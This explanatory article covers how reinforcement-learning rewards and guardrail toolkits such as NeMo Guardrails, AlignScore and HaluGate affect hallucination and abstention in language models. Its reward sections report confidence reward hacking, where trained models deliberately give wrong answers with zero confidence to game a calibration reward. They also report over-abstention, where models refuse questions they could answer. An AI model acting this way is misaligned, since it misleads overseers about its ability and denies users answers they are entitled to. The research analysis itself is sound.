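GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common algorithm for this kind of training. The model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. Suppose that out of eight attempts at a question, one is a lucky guess that earns 1, five are wrong and earn 0, and two are "I don't know" and also earn 0. The average reward is 1/8, so the lucky guess becomes more likely, and the algorithm penalises "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer.

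Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the harm this training does on questions that have no answer. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition maths problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits that the numbers start at 1. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, although the problem no longer has a unique solution.

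The researchers trained four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary maths problems. Although every prompt invited the model to say "I don't know", all four refused fewer unanswerable questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with ones made unanswerable, and rewarding the model for refusing them, largely reversed the effect. The same model then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy was 85% instead of 90% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and 50% instead of 57% on a harder competition, but it didn't change on another set, MATH-500. With half the training problems made unanswerable, a related model's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

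The effect of the training also seemed to carry over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% before. But all the answerable questions in the study were about maths, so Shi and colleagues didn't show whether the model had learned to recognise impossible factual questions or had begun to refuse factual questions in general. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the alterations o3-mini had made for the training data, and about 13% failed.

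### Paying for "I don't know"

The obvious fix is to give a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule from the previous section with λ in place of L, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way with λ = 1. In the group of eight attempts above, the average reward becomes −0.5, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. With five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average would be +0.5, and abstaining would become less likely. The same fixed rewards can therefore encourage abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourage it on those it usually gets right.

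On average across four sets of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, initially got 32% right and 53% wrong. Right-or-wrong training raised both figures, to 37% and 63%, by eliminating abstention. With the three-way reward, the model got 31% right and 21% wrong. Compared with right-or-wrong training, that is about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This is a much better trade-off than the consistency check achieved on the larger models of 2025. When the models also received retrieved documents, the three-way reward led to 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones.

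These results depend on an accurate grader. Wei and colleagues used a language model to judge answers. When they tried a rule-based checker instead, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. Such a checker can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and penalizing correct answers can train the model to abstain.

### From bluffing to needless refusal

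Developers can also change the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If abstaining earns *a* points, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The second column shows this threshold, and the other figures are percentages of all questions.

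| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At the top of the table, the models guess when they don't know the answer. This is rational because each question has four options, so even a blind guess is right 25% of the time. At the bottom, Granite refuses every question, including those it could have answered. RLHF developers face the same choice when they weigh caution against helpfulness, but human preferences have no explicit threshold.

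Qwen's results look better, but with the highest abstention reward it still lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Before this training, it got 65% right and 27% wrong when it could choose "I don't know". The test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem on open-ended maths, where the trained Granite model never abstained. It had almost never answered "I don't know" before this training, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward. Using supervised examples to teach the model to abstain beforehand solved this but lowered its accuracy.

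### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that TruthRL's reward can drive a model to abstain on everything. They traced this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which early in training far outnumber the other groups that affect abstention. Abstaining always scores above average in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to find more right answers. If every attempt is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. This happened with the smallest batches they tried.

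KARL makes the reward depend on the group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which keeps the model searching for answers. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

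The following results are for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
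| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Compared with the released models, KARL reduced wrong answers by 38.6 and 20.3 percentage points and raised accuracy by 4.0 and 3.3 points. But right-or-wrong training on the same questions raised Llama's accuracy to 56.3%, so with KARL the model was 13.6 points less accurate than it could have been. On other question sets, accuracy with KARL ranged from 3.7 points below to 2.0 points above that of the released models.

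KARL also uses a rather lax standard for what a model knows. If a model gets a question right 15% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 73% chance that at least one will be right, in which case KARL penalizes abstaining. Gao and colleagues see this as encouraging the model to use its knowledge, but a user who needs reliable answers might consider such answers guesses.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explained the collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They treat abstention as a gate that opens with probability s, and the model answers only when the gate is open. Each training step changes the gate by an amount proportional to s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. The drift penalty, which should pull the model back towards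 its starting behaviour, contains the same factor. As the model stops answering, the reward for right answers and the drift penalty therefore both lose their effect.

In this account, collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the model uses shared parameters to decide whether to answer different questions, and training rewards abstaining. With shared parameters, penalties on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones.

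Che and colleagues trained a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters and tracked 500 questions that it could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When the researchers made it answer anyway, it still got 94–97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model continued to answer the easy ones. A model with 7 billion parameters stopped answering just as fast, then resumed answering most of the questions after roughly 6,000 steps. They ran the larger model only once.

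A developer who watched only the average reward during training would mistake the collapse for progress. The reward starts below zero because the model gives many wrong answers, and rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

TruthRL's success is consistent with this. It used the mild penalty of λ = 1, and a model that can draw on retrieved documents may not lose points on average by answering every question. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave more right answers than wrong ones on TruthRL's main dataset when it had such documents. It gave more wrong answers than right ones on Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues trained it.

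### Rewarding honest confidence

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence, and the developer applies a confidence threshold only after deployment. In their tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy and calibration also improved.

A reward for honest confidence can favour deliberately wrong answers. The Brier score, a standard measure, penalises a forecast by the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence has an average penalty of 0.24. It could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would make its calibration perfect but its answers useless.

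Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and they observed it in a model with 3 billion parameters that they trained on the Brier score alone. The model got almost no questions right, and by the end of training it sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence.

Adding a point for each right answer helps if the calibration penalty isn't too heavy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and every answer loses k times its Brier penalty. A model that is right with probability p and reports that probability earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 1, this is p², which is never below the zero points for a deliberate error. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model scores higher by deliberately giving wrong answers to questions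 it would probably get wrong.

The experiments fit this pattern. On questions with some of the source documents missing, training for correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. Accuracy was nearly the same with k = 1, at 63% and 20%, but fell to 53% and 10% with k = 2, a much larger relative loss on the hard questions. On one set of difficult maths problems, the model trained with k = 2 stopped giving correct answers entirely, though it showed no clear damage on an easier set. Testing a hackable reward on one dataset may therefore miss damage that appears on another.

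Tan and colleagues also found that, among rewards that gave models no incentive to fail on purpose, rewarding only correctness made them the most overconfident. Some of the other rewards made the models well calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. This suggests that honesty about confidence need not reduce accuracy, at least in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

### Training a model to follow a stated target

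A fixed penalty suits only one kind of user. The alternative is to state a target in the prompt, such as 90% reliability, and train one model to meet whatever target it is given. The models in the previous section mostly ignored such targets or followed them poorly, and an earlier attempt to train for them also failed.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) attributes the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Take a group with six abstentions and two wrong answers. A target of 50% sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, and a target of 90% sets it at 9. But the standard deviation also becomes nine times larger, so the scaled rewards are the same for both targets. Groups that also include correct answers would preserve some of the difference, but they are rare. The model therefore has almost no way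 to learn what the target means.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so without the division, a few groups with high targets can dominate training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets as training went on. This scaling doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it multiplies all three rewards for a question by the same positive number.

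The method was tested on models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

The models also kept nearly all of their ability to answer. With a target of zero, meaning the model should answer everything, the smaller model got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% after standard right-or-wrong training. The larger model got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%. Users can therefore still get guesses if they want them, unlike with a model trained with a fixed penalty.

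The method works much better for reasoning than for recall. On GSM8K, both models met every accuracy target set in the prompt. On a revised version of SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the larger model's accuracy fell short by 37 percentage points on average across the targets. Since the targets averaged 45%, the answers it chose to give were hardly more reliable than its guesses, of which only 8% were right. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder for the model to separate questions it can answer from those it can't. Abstaining still reduced the total number of wrong answers.

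### Evidence from larger models

The largest model Wei and colleagues trained with TruthRL was Llama 3.3 70B. Across four sets of questions, its wrong answers fell from 29% to 21%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. OpenAI's GPT-5, tested for comparison, got 28% wrong and 65% right. After training, Llama 70B declined to answer more often than GPT-5, but it also answered fewer questions correctly. It improved less than the 8-billion-parameter models, partly because it made fewer errors to begin with.

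The developers of the leading models publish little about how they reward abstention, so outsiders can only judge by results. Shi, Zhao and Song note that OpenAI's reasoning models of early 2025 hallucinated more than models without reasoning training. That is what one would expect from a reward that scores answers only as right or wrong. GPT-5-mini later declined to answer far more questions than o4-mini had. As of late 2026, two Gemini 4 models have hallucination rates of 4% on AA-Omniscience. Developers can make large models more cautious, but these figures don't show which rewards they used or how many correct answers the models lost by being more cautious.

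Scale may remove one cause of the collapse. Che and colleagues calculate that at least 33 of the leading models that Artificial Analysis tested in 2025 would have met its starting condition at λ = 1, because they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the current questions right, so at the same penalty it would score 79 − 21 = 58 points per 100 questions even if it answered every question and got all the rest wrong. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, it would score 79 − 9 × 21 = −110. The strongest models could therefore still collapse if developers trained them to the standard that a hospital or law firm might want.

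## How do guardrail toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails check an answer?

Guardrail toolkits compare a finished answer with other text, usually source documents or further answers from the same model, and block or label the answer if the two don't match. A *guardrail* is software around a model that checks, changes or blocks its inputs or outputs. It doesn't change the model, so it works even with one that the developer can't retrain. Blocking an answer can keep a false statement from the user, but it is a form of abstention because the check doesn't produce a correct answer.

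NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (*NeMo Guardrails*, 2023) describe it as a proxy between the user and the model. Each message goes to the toolkit, which controls what reaches the model and what the user gets back. The researchers advise developers to use it alongside training methods such as RLHF, and not to rely on it alone where safety is at stake.

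### Rails and flows

NVIDIA calls each check in NeMo Guardrails a *rail* and now lists five types. Input rails check the user's message, and output rails check the reply. Dialog rails steer the conversation. Retrieval rails act on passages fetched from a document collection, and execution rails act on custom code or outside tools that the bot runs. The 2023 paper had only two categories and classed fact-checking as an execution rail, but the current documentation classes it as an output rail.

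Developers switch rails on in a settings file written in YAML, a plain-text format, and put the prompts for the checks in another file. They script the conversation in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python. Colang gives each message a *canonical form*, a short label for what it means. "How long do I have to return a lamp?" and "Can I send this lamp back?" might both become `ask about returns`. A *flow* sets out what happens next. For a furniture shop's bot, a three-line flow could name that label, set the variable `$check_facts` to true, and name the reply, `explain return policy`.

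### One question, five model calls

Suppose a customer asks this bot how long she has to return a lamp, and the return period in the shop's documents is 30 days. The next table shows how the toolkit handles her question, using the dialogue stages described in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*. It assumes the self-check versions of the rails, which work by prompting a language model.

| Stage | What happens | Model calls |
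|---|---|---|
| Input rail | The model judges whether the message is harmful or tries to make it break its rules | 1 |
| Dialog rail: intent | The toolkit finds similar example questions, and the model picks the label `ask about returns` | 1 |
| Dialog rail: next step | A flow matches the label, so the toolkit follows it | 0 |
| Execution rail | The flow runs no outside tool, so there is nothing to check | 0 |
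| Retrieval rail | The toolkit fetches the passage about returns, and a rail could mask personal data in it | 0 |
| Reply | The model writes an answer from the passage | 1 |
| Output rail: moderation | The model judges whether the answer is harmful | 1 |
| Output rail: fact-checking | The model judges whether the passage supports the answer | 1 |

A bot without guardrails would need one call, so four of these five are extra. Only the last of the five concerns hallucination. If no flow matched the question, the model would also have to propose the next step, making six calls. The rail that compares several answers would add three more.

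Developers can merge the three dialogue stages into a single call, at some risk to quality. Merging saves two calls when no flow matches. It saves none for the lamp question, because the flow overrides the next step the model proposed and the toolkit has to make another call to write the reply.

Rebedea and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the dialogue stages alone made a reply take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary one. The calls have to run in sequence because each uses the result of the one before.

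A flow can also end in a fixed message that the developer wrote in advance. The model doesn't write the answer, so it can't invent a return period, and the toolkit makes one fewer call to the model. The model can still pick the wrong label, which gives the customer a correct answer to a different question. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports a test of this on 231 questions to a bank, covering 77 kinds of request. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo picked the expected label 38% of the time, or 73% when the toolkit could substitute the most similar label on the developer's list. Gemini 1.0 Pro reached 89% in March 2024. Current models probably do better, but someone still has to write the fixed answers, so this method suits a narrow range of tasks.

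### Checking an answer against documents

The default fact-checking rail uses a prompt that gives the model the retrieved passages as "evidence" and the bot's answer as a "hypothesis". The model must answer yes or no to whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, without using any other knowledge. If the bot told the customer that she had 60 days, the model should answer no.

This tests only grounding, so if the shop's documents were out of date, an outdated answer would pass.

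According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the fact-checking rail runs only when a flow has set `$check_facts` to true, so developers can check important answers and skip small talk. The rail converts the checking model's yes or no into a number between 0 and 1 and blocks anything below 0.5. It uses a number mainly for consistency with other rails. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 wouldn't make the check stricter, because the model still only answers yes or no. A developer who wants a stricter check has to reword the prompt or choose a different checking model.

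If the token limit is set too low, a checker that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. The rail then blocks the answer, even if it is correct.

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the large model with a much smaller one trained for the job. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes the method. AlignScore is built on RoBERTa, an older language model that reads text but doesn't write it, and was trained on data from seven tasks, including fact verification and summarisation. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, then scores every sentence against every chunk. Each sentence keeps its highest score, because support from one chunk is enough, and the final score is the average of these.

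The cut-off matters because the scores are averaged. Suppose the bot replies in three sentences that the customer can return the lamp, that it must be unused, and that she has 60 days, which is wrong. If the sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65. A cut-off of 0.7 would block the answer, but a cut-off of 0.5 would let it through. NVIDIA got its best results with 0.7. Yet according to NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*, the rail uses the same flow as the self-check, which blocks only below 0.5. Developers who want a cut-off of 0.7 have to set it themselves.

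NVIDIA recommends a purpose-built detector if the main model doesn't follow the checking prompt reliably. One option is Lynx, a language model from Patronus AI that comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Patronus Lynx Integration* explains that Lynx checks that the answer adds nothing to the passages and doesn't contradict them. Lynx returns true or false and may give its reasoning, which the standard flow doesn't use. The rail has no numerical cut-off, so its strictness depends on the prompt and the version of Lynx. If the toolkit can't find a verdict in the output, it treats the answer as a hallucination and blocks it.

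Patronus also sells a hosted service that can run Lynx together with other evaluators, such as one that judges whether the answer is relevant to the question. Most evaluators give a score from 0 to 1, with a default pass mark of 0.5. With NVIDIA's *Patronus Evaluate API Integration*, a developer can also control strictness by requiring an answer to pass every evaluator or only one.

NVIDIA's *Third-Party APIs* lists a similar "faithfulness" check from the company Fiddler. OpenAI has its own toolkit. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that compares each claim with the developer's documents, using an adjustable confidence threshold that is 0.7 in the sample settings.

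NVIDIA tested its fact-checking rail in November 2023 and added Gemini 1.0 Pro to the test in March 2024. It used 100 questions from MS MARCO, a public dataset, each with a passage and a correct answer. It made a second set of 100 by changing the answers so that the passages no longer supported them.

| Checker | Supported answers accepted | Unsupported answers caught | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
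| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 92% | 69% | 189 ms |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 76% | 89% | 435 ms |
| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 93% | 272 ms |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92% | 93% | 705 ms |
| AlignScore, base version | 81% | 88% | 23 ms |
| AlignScore, large version | 87% | 90% | 46 ms |

The large AlignScore model did better overall than all three OpenAI models and took much less time, although its measured time excludes network delays. When NVIDIA ran it as a separate service, a check took about 220 ms.

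The language models in this table are now outdated. Rebedea and colleagues had reported that gpt-3.5-turbo was better than text-davinci-003 at catching unsupported answers and worse at accepting supported ones, which is the reverse of what the table shows. The test used only 100 answers of each kind, so gaps of four or six points could easily be due to chance. Even so, results from the same prompt ranged from 69% to 93% depending on the model that answered it.

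### Checking an answer against other answers

When there are no documents, the toolkit can ask the model the same question again and compare the answers. This rail adapts a method from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). Both that method and the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA rely on guesses varying more between answers than known facts do.

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer separately. In its most accurate version, the model writes one main answer and 20 further ones with more randomness. A language model then judges whether each of the 20 supports each sentence in the main answer. A sentence's score is the fraction of the 20 that don't support it, so a sentence giving a date that only 5 support would score 0.75.

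Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 had written. Human readers had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers ranked the sentences by score and measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, averaged over all cut-offs. SelfCheckGPT got 93%, compared with 73% for random ranking. Picking out the accurate sentences was harder, and SelfCheckGPT got 67%, compared with 27% for random ranking.

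The passages average eight sentences, so this version needs about 160 comparisons per passage. Cutting the number of further answers from 20 to four reduced the correlation between the method's passage scores and the human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76. Comparing each passage with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article, instead of with further answers, raised the correlation to 0.86.

NVIDIA's rail is a version that needs much less computation. By default, the model writes two extra answers, and the toolkit then prompts it for a yes-or-no judgment on whether the original agrees with them. That takes only three calls, but it gives a single verdict on the entire answer, so one invented date among eight sentences is easier to overlook. The sample prompt also has no rule for cases where the extra answers disagree with each other. If the original and one extra answer give 1931 and the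 other gives 1934, the prompt leaves it to the model to judge whether that counts as agreement. As with the other self-check, the main way to adjust strictness is to rewrite the prompt.

NVIDIA's published test of this rail, from June 2023, used questions with false premises, such as "What is the capital of the moon?" An answer counted as caught if the model recognised the problem or the rail intervened. The older text-davinci-003 recognised none of the questions, and with the rail the figure was 70%. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rail raised it from 65% to 90%, and for Gemini 1.0 Pro, tested in March 2024, from 60% to 80%. (The main text of the 2023 paper gives 95% for gpt-3.5-turbo, but its appendix agrees with the 90%.)

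These figures are weak evidence that the rail works on ordinary questions. The 2023 paper's list had only 20 questions, so each one counts for five percentage points. More importantly, the questions were chosen because they have no right answer, so a rail that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Another rail that needs no documents uses a service from Cleanlab to give each answer a trustworthiness score. In a customer-support example from an NVIDIA post, the bot withholds answers that score below 0.7 and hands the customer to another agent. In the English version of the post, NVIDIA presents this as a way to build "hallucination-free AI applications", but none of its published tests comes close to supporting that description.

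### After a failed check

The message the customer sees depends on which rail blocked the answer. If the default fact-checking rail blocks the answer about the lamp, the bot replies, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." The toolkit gives the same reply to harmful requests, so the customer may think she has broken a rule. Lynx and the answer-comparison rail use "I don't know the answer to that", which is closer to the truth. Developers can replace either message.

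The answer-comparison rail can also warn instead of blocking. The customer then gets the answer, followed by a message that the answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate. The customer still receives any correct answers that the check would have blocked, but has to work out which ones are correct.

A developer could also rewrite the answer. Some of the Patronus evaluators mark the words or sentences that seem to be invented, so the developer could delete them and send the rest. In the lamp example, the remaining reply would be true but unhelpful, because the part she asked about would be gone.

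The standard flows for these rails don't retry after an answer fails the check. Developers can add a retry in Colang, or in Python through custom actions. Each retry takes at least two more calls, one to generate the new answer and one to check it. It also adds another chance that the checker will pass a wrong answer.

### NVIDIA's compliance and speed figures

The toolkit's best-known results are for detecting policy violations, not hallucinations. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that guardrails raised detection from 75% to 98.9% and added about half a second to each response. NVIDIA measured this on 215 in-house conversations with a company chatbot running Llama 3.1 70B. The rails checked for unsafe content, attempts to get round the rules, and off-topic requests, but did not check facts.

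Average response time rose by about half a second, from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds, when small specialised models did the checks. Self-check rails that send every question to the main model could take considerably longer, especially if that model reasons before it answers.

### HaluGate: deciding first whether to check

NeMo Guardrails relies on the developer to choose which topics need fact-checking. HaluGate, which the open-source project vLLM introduced in December 2025, instead uses a classifier to predict from the user's prompt whether the reply will need checking. For example, the reply to a question about Einstein's date of birth needs checking, but a poem about autumn doesn't. The classifier takes about 12 ms and was right on 96.4% of its validation examples.

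Skipping unnecessary checks saves time because the later stages slow down as the source text gets longer, from about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens to 365 ms for 16,000. vLLM puts the efficiency gain at 72.2%. But it also estimates that only about 35% of prompts are non-factual, and skipping those shouldn't save much more than 35% of the work unless their source texts are unusually long.

HaluGate checks answers to factual prompts against the results of any tools the model called, such as a database search. In vLLM's example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. A small detector labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, and by default flags unsupported tokens only when its confidence is at least 80%. In the example, it flags only "1950" and "500 meters". Another small model then compares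 each flagged phrase with the tool results and marks it as contradicted or unsupported, or drops the flag if the results support it.

On its own, the detector misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The model that reviews the flags can remove wrong ones, but it cannot catch hallucinations that the detector missed. vLLM's announcement gives no accuracy figure for the two combined. The complete check does not call a large language model, and it typically adds 76 ms, or 162 ms in the slowest cases.

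Developers can have HaluGate block a flagged answer, insert a warning, or only record the problem. They can also let the answer through with a hidden label for the application to act on, for example by sending the answer to a human reviewer. According to *Hallucination*, vLLM Semantic Router's current documentation, they can turn the check on only for the kinds of request that need it. If the model answers a factual question without calling a tool, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with, so it can label the answer as unverified but can't judge whether it is true.

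## Why do guardrails catch only some hallucinations?

Guardrails miss some hallucinations because they compare an answer with more answers from the same model, another model's judgment, or a source document, and any of these can be wrong. Developers can catch more hallucinations by making a check stricter, but this also blocks more correct answers.

### What a check stops and what it costs

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false. A check catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, so it lets 10 false answers through and blocks 95 correct ones. A stricter version catches 95% of the false answers but wrongly flags 30% of the correct ones.

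| | No check | Ordinary check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers delivered | 950 | 855 | 665 |
| False answers delivered | 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Error rate among delivered answers | 5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Correct answers blocked | 0 | 95 | 285 |
| Share of blocked answers that were correct | – | 70% | 86% |

The ordinary check blocks about 2.4 correct answers for each false one it stops. The strict check stops 7.5 more false answers than the ordinary check but blocks 190 more correct ones, or about 25 for each additional false answer stopped.

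Even with the ordinary check, most alarms are false because correct answers outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. The share of false alarms grows as errors become rarer. If a better model made only 5 errors in 1,000 answers, the same check would stop 4 of them and block about 100 correct answers, so 96% of its alarms would be false. The check may then no longer be worth running, even if it was useful on the older model.

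When few answers are false, most of a guardrail's alarms can be wrong, and tests that contain many false answers hide this problem. Half the answers in NVIDIA's fact-checking test were unsupported. The large AlignScore model caught 90% of those and wrongly rejected 13% of the supported ones, so 87% of its alarms were right. If only 5 in 100 answers were unsupported and these rates stayed the same, 27% of its alarms would be right.

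### Errors that come back every time

A check that compares several answers from one model works only if the model's errors vary. The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model answers a question ten times, and a language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the score is

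−Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The score is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if each has a different meaning. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random false answer as more suspect than a random correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, averaged 0.698. The models tested are now old, and the largest was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

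Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms over trivial differences. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it gave only the year in some answers and the full date in others. The method counted these compatible answers as a disagreement.

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't cover errors a model has learned and repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 15 further answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them matched the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost from the definition, since sixteen matching answers look the same whether the model knows the fact or has learned it wrongly.

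They also found that in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers to the same question became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend continues, comparing a model's answers will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on graduate-level science questions, collecting 50 answers to each. In 77% of cases, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed, but the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step before answering, the majority answer was wrong 28% of the time at the same level of agreement. The questions were multiple choice with four options, which makes agreement easier, and Ding found that some of the agreement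 came from a bias toward certain positions in the list. The figures may be lower for open questions.

A model can be confidently wrong on a question it is able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined hallucinations on such questions. In one setting, a Mistral model's certainty was above the paper's cut-off in about 20% of its hallucinations.

### Reading a model's internal activity

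A *probe* can also check an answer. It is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The model doesn't have to generate extra answers for a probe, and hidden states can contain information that the finished text doesn't show.

But a probe may detect recall rather than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. In one of their examples, a model wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. This error produces hidden states much like those produced by recalling a fact.

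The researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer, and classed an error as association-driven if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, existing detectors had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on association-driven errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest. Training the model to refuse worked on only 33% of association-driven errors, compared with 82% of the others.

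Association-driven errors are also concentrated among well-known subjects. They made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so a detector tested on obscure ones could perform better in testing than in use.

A probe can also read the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a second model, the observer, reads the source passages, the question and the finished answer, and a probe reads the observer's hidden states. This works even if the model that wrote the answer is available only through a company's website or programming interface.

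LettuceDetect, which labels individual unsupported words as HaluGate's detector does, was tested on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six older models wrote from source passages. Of the 2,700 test answers, 34.9% contained something the passages didn't support. The next table reports F1, which combines the share of these unsupported answers that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

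| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked directly | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms (different machine) |
| Probe reading Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
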